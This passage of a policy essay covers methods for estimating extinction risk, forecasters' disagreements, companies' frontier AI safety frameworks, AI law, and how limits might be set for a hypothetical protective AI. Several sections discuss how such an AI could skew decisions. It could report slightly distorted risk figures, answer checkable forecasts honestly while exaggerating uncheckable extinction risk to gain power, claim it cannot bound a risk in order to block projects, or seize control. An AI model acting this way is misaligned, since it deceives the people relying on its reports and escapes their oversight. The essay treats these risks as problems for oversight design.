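For most dangers, there is nothing as precise as the collider calculations. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, review 67 estimates of the probability of extinction and other global catastrophes. They informally rate each method on rigour, meaning how well it uses the limited evidence, and on how well it handles uncertainty.

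| Method | How it works | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | infers how long humanity will last from how long it has lasted, or how many people have lived | very low | very low |
| Extrapolation | extends the record of past events, such as asteroid impacts or laboratory infections | low | low |
| Fault tree | maps the smaller failures that could combine to cause a disaster | medium | low |
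| Bayesian network | does the same, but allows one failure to make another more likely | medium to high | high |
| Adapted scientific model | applies an existing model of the climate or influenza to extreme outcomes | high | high |
| One person's judgement | relies on an expert's opinion | low to medium | very low |

Researchers rarely use the better methods. Beard and colleagues found no Bayesian network applied directly to existential risk, and 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Using the same method doesn't guarantee agreement. Two sets of scientists used one simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

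Rough estimates are still good enough for some purposes. A government deciding which danger to tackle first needs only a ranking, as Rowe and Beard (2018) note in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Enforcing a limit takes much more accuracy. They cite an estimate that puts the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between America and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the limit were 1% a year, nobody could tell from this range whether the risk was below the limit.

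### How far forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 7,800. If the limit were 1 in 5,000 a year, the specialists' estimate would be above it and the superforecasters' estimate below it.

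*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. For a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

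Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that specialists and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had tested them.

More recent estimates vary with how fast forecasters assume AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030. Forecasters have been poor judges of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025,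 a result to which superforecasters in 2022 had given only a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

### When a superintelligence makes the estimate

A superintelligent AI could narrow these disagreements. It might build a Bayesian network too large for any human team, find the mistake in a 30-step argument, or notice a danger everyone else had missed. Its own f could be far below one in a thousand.

The people relying on it would have to use a different f, which includes the chance that the AI is dishonest or has a fault they can't detect. Suppose they are 99.9% confident in the AI, and the risk of extinction is one in a million if their confidence is misplaced. When the AI reports a risk of 10^−15, their own estimate should again be about 10^−9. To lower it, they would need better reasons to trust the AI, which a smaller reported risk wouldn't give them.

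If nobody can check the figure, whoever produces it can in effect decide the case, regardless of who set the limit. Suppose the AI reports that the test project's risk is one in 100 billion. The project passes the limit that experts could scale up from Canvey Island, the cost-benefit test, the five voters' median and the strictest limit derived from their extrapolated preferences. Its risk is also far below one in a million, the earlier example of a level at which consent becomes necessary. If the AI instead reports one in 100,000, the project fails all four tests and exceeds the consent level.

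An AI could change the decision with a small distortion. The cost-benefit test allows the project if its risk is at most about 12 in a billion, so an AI could get it banned by reporting 13 instead of 11, and no human would notice. Strict consent, with no exemption for small risks, also depends on the AI reporting accurately, because people can't give the informed agreement that Feinberg required if the information is wrong.

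A human team whose work nobody could follow would have the same power, and so would a company that could adjust the AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of who builds and checks models of AI risk as inseparable from the technical design.

Some arguments are much easier to check than to find. If the AI discovered that the conditions of an experiment had already occurred a trillion times in nature, physicists could check the astronomical evidence themselves. A second AI could also check the first one's work, but that helps less if both AIs have the same fault. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake common to both would make that about 100 times more likely.

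### What a good forecasting record can prove

People could test the AI on predictions they can check. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If the AI gave a 1% chance to each of 10,000 unrelated events and about 100 of them happened, people would have good reason to trust its 1% estimates.

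AI systems are already good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute warned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that have not been updated.

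Forecasters can also score well by using someone else's estimate. On half the benchmark's questions, they see the price from a prediction market or a similar forecasting platform, which is already a good estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, finds that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. An unprecedented experiment would have no such price, and nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction.

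A bigger obstacle is that the tests can't check very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a million scores 10^−12 and a forecast of one in a billion scores 10^−18, so both look perfect. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below p, an investigator needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure, or three billion trials for a risk of one in a billion.

Ord and his co-authors suggest testing the same theory on smaller, more common disasters. If an AI predicted how often viruses would escape from laboratories and how many people each escape would kill, comparing those predictions with years of records could show that its model was bad. Near misses can add evidence. If asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there would be a 67% chance that a century of records included no impact, but astronomers could still count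 similar asteroids that passed close by.

Extrapolating from those smaller disasters to extinction is difficult. Suppose two models give the same frequency for accidents that kill at least one person. In the first, the chance of at least N deaths is proportional to 1/N^0.9, and in the second it is proportional to 1/N^1.1. At 1,000 deaths the models differ by a factor of four, which might take decades of records to detect. At 8.2 billion deaths they differ by a factor of nearly 100. The pattern might also stop holding at much lower death tolls, because a virus that kills millions in cities may never reach remote islands.

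Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones either. By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and their views on long-term risk, so the scores couldn't be used to decide whose extinction estimate to believe. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much more clear-cut than real situations.

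An AI might also know which of its predictions people could check. If it wanted more power, it could make those predictions honestly and exaggerate only the risk of extinction, which nobody can check. A good record is therefore strong evidence that the AI is competent, but much weaker evidence that its estimate of extinction risk is honest.

### Setting limits without a reliable figure

The protective AI's designers could require a margin of safety. If the limit were one in a billion, the AI might approve only projects with a calculated risk below one in a trillion. This protects against an estimate that is a few hundred times too low, but does little to protect against a flawed argument, because lowering the calculated risk c leaves f × u unchanged.

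A better margin would apply to f × u itself. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and his co-authors suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw (f). The risk if the argument is flawed (u) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The test project's $1 billion benefit offsets only 100 expected deaths, so with the same f, its u would have to be below about 1 in 8,200.

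Designers can lower f × u by giving a project several independent defences. The physicists who assessed black holes at the collider used several arguments in this way. They expected any black holes to evaporate almost at once. If the black holes lasted, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly should also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Sealed buildings and remote sites can provide similar defences against viruses.

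A second approach is to ban any activity unless someone can show that its risk is below the limit. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to impose the danger. Taken literally, it would forbid ordinary life, as a limit of zero would. Ord and his co-authors answer a similar objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it could not plausibly end the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. A workable ban would therefore cover only activities that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

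Like Kent's limit, the ban could still block a test of asteroid defences that would make humanity safer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. The ban also gives the estimator a new power, because an AI that wanted to stop a project would only have to say that it couldn't find a bound.

The limit could instead apply to kinds of activity. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit whole categories of weapons without setting an acceptable probability. Some AI companies' capability thresholds use a related idea. A protective AI might forbid making a virus more contagious or creating physical conditions that don't occur in nature. People could check whether a laboratory had broken such a rule without knowing the chance that its work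 would kill everyone.

The drawback is that these rules ignore differences within a category. A ban on altering contagious viruses would stop a careful vaccine project along with a reckless one. Like a limit per activity, a list doesn't limit the total risk. Someone has to use rough probabilities to write the list, but they can do that in public over several years, without having to accept a new figure from the AI for every project.

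For extinction risks, rules about kinds of activity seem the safest starting point while people can't check the AI, with exceptions for projects that prevent a larger danger. Under such rules, the test project could go ahead if its experiment repeats something that has happened countless times in nature. If the experiment creates something entirely new, the project would have to wait, even though the AI puts the risk at only one in a billion. The rules would be weakest against dangers that nobody had thought to list. If the AI reported such a danger, people would have to decide whether to believe the AI before adding the danger to the list.

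## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable today

Nobody has built a protective AI, but a few companies already decide how much danger their most capable AI systems may pose to everyone else. Their record is some evidence of whether the people who run a powerful system would let anyone else set its risk limit.

### Companies write their own limits

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on cyberattacks, AI that acts on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They differ on where the thresholds lie, how often to test, and whether a company would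 delete a dangerous model or only pause its development.

Most thresholds describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Companies can test for an ability more easily than estimate the chance of a disaster. But the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted customers can use.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, although a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

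Companies did especially badly at setting a risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the rest less than 10%. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. No company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing thousands of people. Google DeepMind sets no acceptable level for the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers never intended, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

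None of the twelve companies explained how it had arrived at its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI's leaders make the company's final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after precautions, though the board can overrule them. They can decide without the company's safety advisory group.

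These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the finding that probabilities are missing doesn't depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria.

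### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, it also asks them to leave a safety margin below their thresholds, to give reasons for releasing a model and, in some circumstances, to bring in independent assessors.

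The code lets a developer express risk as a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, and nobody could compare such a rating with a limit of one in a billion. It also calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying which methods qualify, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on this. European law therefore regulates how a company assesses risk in much more detail than how much risk it may accept.

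California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds. These thresholds don't limit the probability of a catastrophe, and they would put an accident that killed 60 people in the same class as human extinction.

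Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a standard that all companies share. A company that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it also leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

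### Measuring risk from a moving baseline

Many developers ask how much danger a new model would add, rather than how much there would be in total. This added danger, called marginal risk, depends on the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure that is easier to estimate than total risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine, withholding a model may not protect anyone.

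Developers compare new models with different baselines, which may be human performance, the technology of 2023, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes AI systems that are already available. If the baseline includes those systems, it rises with every release.

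Suppose the yearly risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at one in a million, and each new model adds another one in a million. A company approves any model that adds no more than that to the risk from existing models.

| Models released | Total yearly risk | Latest model's addition to existing risk | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
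| 5 | 6 in a million | 1 in a million | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 21 in a million | 1 in a million | 20 in a million |

The company approves all 20 models, and the total risk rises to 21 times its original level. If the company had kept the original baseline, it would have rejected the second model.

Competition can also weaken safeguards on models already in use. GovAI found that some frameworks let a company relax its precautions once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a clause, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind added a similar provision in its latest revision. If one company cuts its safeguards, others may follow, and each can truthfully say that it added little risk.

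*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) warns that if companies take into account models they merely expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, objects that reasoning about marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks. In its example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%. Each could therefore say that it added only about three percentage points, despite taking an 80% risk of causing a catastrophe.

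The companies' best defence is that a fixed limit would put whoever obeyed it at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that careful developers could fall behind while less careful ones carried on. That is a good reason for a limit that binds every company, but it doesn't make the total risk any more acceptable.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Stelling and colleagues gave that commitment 50%, the joint highest score for a promise to halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the policy in which it no longer promised to pause unilaterally.

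Anthropic gave its reasons at length. It describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. On this view, a company that stops alone gives up its position without removing much of the danger. Anthropic may be right, and Stelling and colleagues cite its explanation as an example of how to change a framework openly. But Anthropic made the change when keeping the promise looked likely to hurt the company, which is when a promise of this kind matters most.

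The new version also dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds. The old one had named them as a possible serious risk but had never settled on a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, succeeded in two of ten. OpenAI's framework classed its model as high-risk and triggered extra safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy required no particular response to the stronger result. (Anthropic could still take precautions by choice.)

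A later case shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on who interprets it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that would significantly help experts make new biological or chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that on a literal reading, this model and many others already gave such help. But it concluded that this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It said it would probably change the wording.

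Anthropic wrote the rule, tested the model, decided what the rule meant and planned the amendment. The rule's threshold may well have been a bad one, and a company should not have to obey a drafting error forever. But an outside body might have reached the same conclusion, and people would have had more reason to trust it.

Other companies have explained themselves less. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August 2025, left them out. It also changed several statements of what xAI "would" do to what it "may" do.

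### Proposals for a common limit

Koessler and colleagues proposed basing thresholds on expected harm. Developers would use a risk model to work out which abilities are too dangerous and then test for those abilities, because the harm estimates are too uncertain to base each release decision on them directly.

Anterola and colleagues developed the idea into a method for comparing companies. For each type of attack, they calculate:

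expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that an AI adds is estimated as the expected harm with the AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that without the AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If the AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the harm rises to $400 million, so the AI adds $300 million. If the AI company lets only vetted customers use the model, and this cuts misuse to a tenth, the AI adds $30 million.

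For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate that unrestricted public access would add about $68 billion of harm from cyberattacks each year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with unrestricted access. They stress that these figures are rough illustrations. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it assumes that AI does not help defenders.

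They therefore also propose a simpler trigger. Every company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing budget. Both April models would have set it off. They found too little evidence to support any numerical limit for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they would watch for a sudden acceleration in progress instead of trying to estimate harm.

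The $1 billion benchmark comes from the state laws, which use it as the threshold for counting a single incident as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues use it as a rough yardstick for annual expected harm. Their method gives regulators a common unit, but somebody still has to choose the limit, because no legislature has said that a company may cause up to $1 billion of expected harm a year.

Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve other people at this stage. Choi and Rogers (2025) want public input into the thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues (2025) suggest panels representing several groups with a stake in the result. A panel could include people who face the danger but don't own shares in the company. It would have to specify the benefits, since surveys have produced very different limits when the benefits differ. It would also need the power to refuse, because a company's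 leaders can ignore advice.

Aviation shows that an outside authority can set the acceptable level of risk. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. Its 1988 guidance set the limit for failures that prevent a safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers have to meet this limit and can't loosen it on the grounds that a competitor's aircraft are less safe. An AI regulator would have a harder job, though, because aviation engineers can test parts separately and learn from accidents that don't threaten humanity's survival.

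### What carries over to a protective AI

The builders of a protective AI would probably keep control of its risk limit unless something stopped them. They would do so partly because of competition, and partly because the people who run a system are usually the first to notice mistakes in its rules or changes in circumstances. A separate body could still hear their arguments and decide whether to change the limit. That body would have to exist before anyone switched the AI on, because afterwards the operators might be too powerful for anyone to impose it on them.

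The AI's rule would also need a fixed baseline. Suppose it allowed any project that raised background risk by no more than 0.1% of its current level. If background risk were one in a million a year, the test project would just pass. But if 1,000 projects in a row each added the most that the rule allowed, background risk would rise to 2.7 times its original level. A fixed yearly total would prevent this. Today's developers have no equivalent, because under their frameworks they mostly assess each kind of danger separately and rarely specify how to add the risks up.

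Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause applies less well to a protective AI. The operator of the only one in the world couldn't argue that a less careful rival would do the same thing anyway. An AI company usually earns more by accepting more risk, but the operator might have incentives in either direction, because a stricter limit could increase its power by letting it forbid more. Fines would be a weak remedy against an operator that commanded a worldwide force of robots.

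Today's frameworks also concern harm from AI, while a protective AI's limit would mostly concern dangers that people create for one another. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons affects what OpenAI does with a model that could help somebody make a virus, but not whether a laboratory may keep the virus. If the test project's volunteers used no AI, none of these frameworks would apply to them.

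The frameworks are more relevant to the danger from the protective AI itself, which might malfunction or seize control. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against losing control of an AI were developers' weakest precautions, with a median score of 6%. A body that set the risk limit would have to add this danger to the others. For example, letting the AI inspect every laboratory would leave humanity less safe if it cut the yearly risk from engineered viruses by three in a million but the extra power raised the risk from the AI by five in a million.
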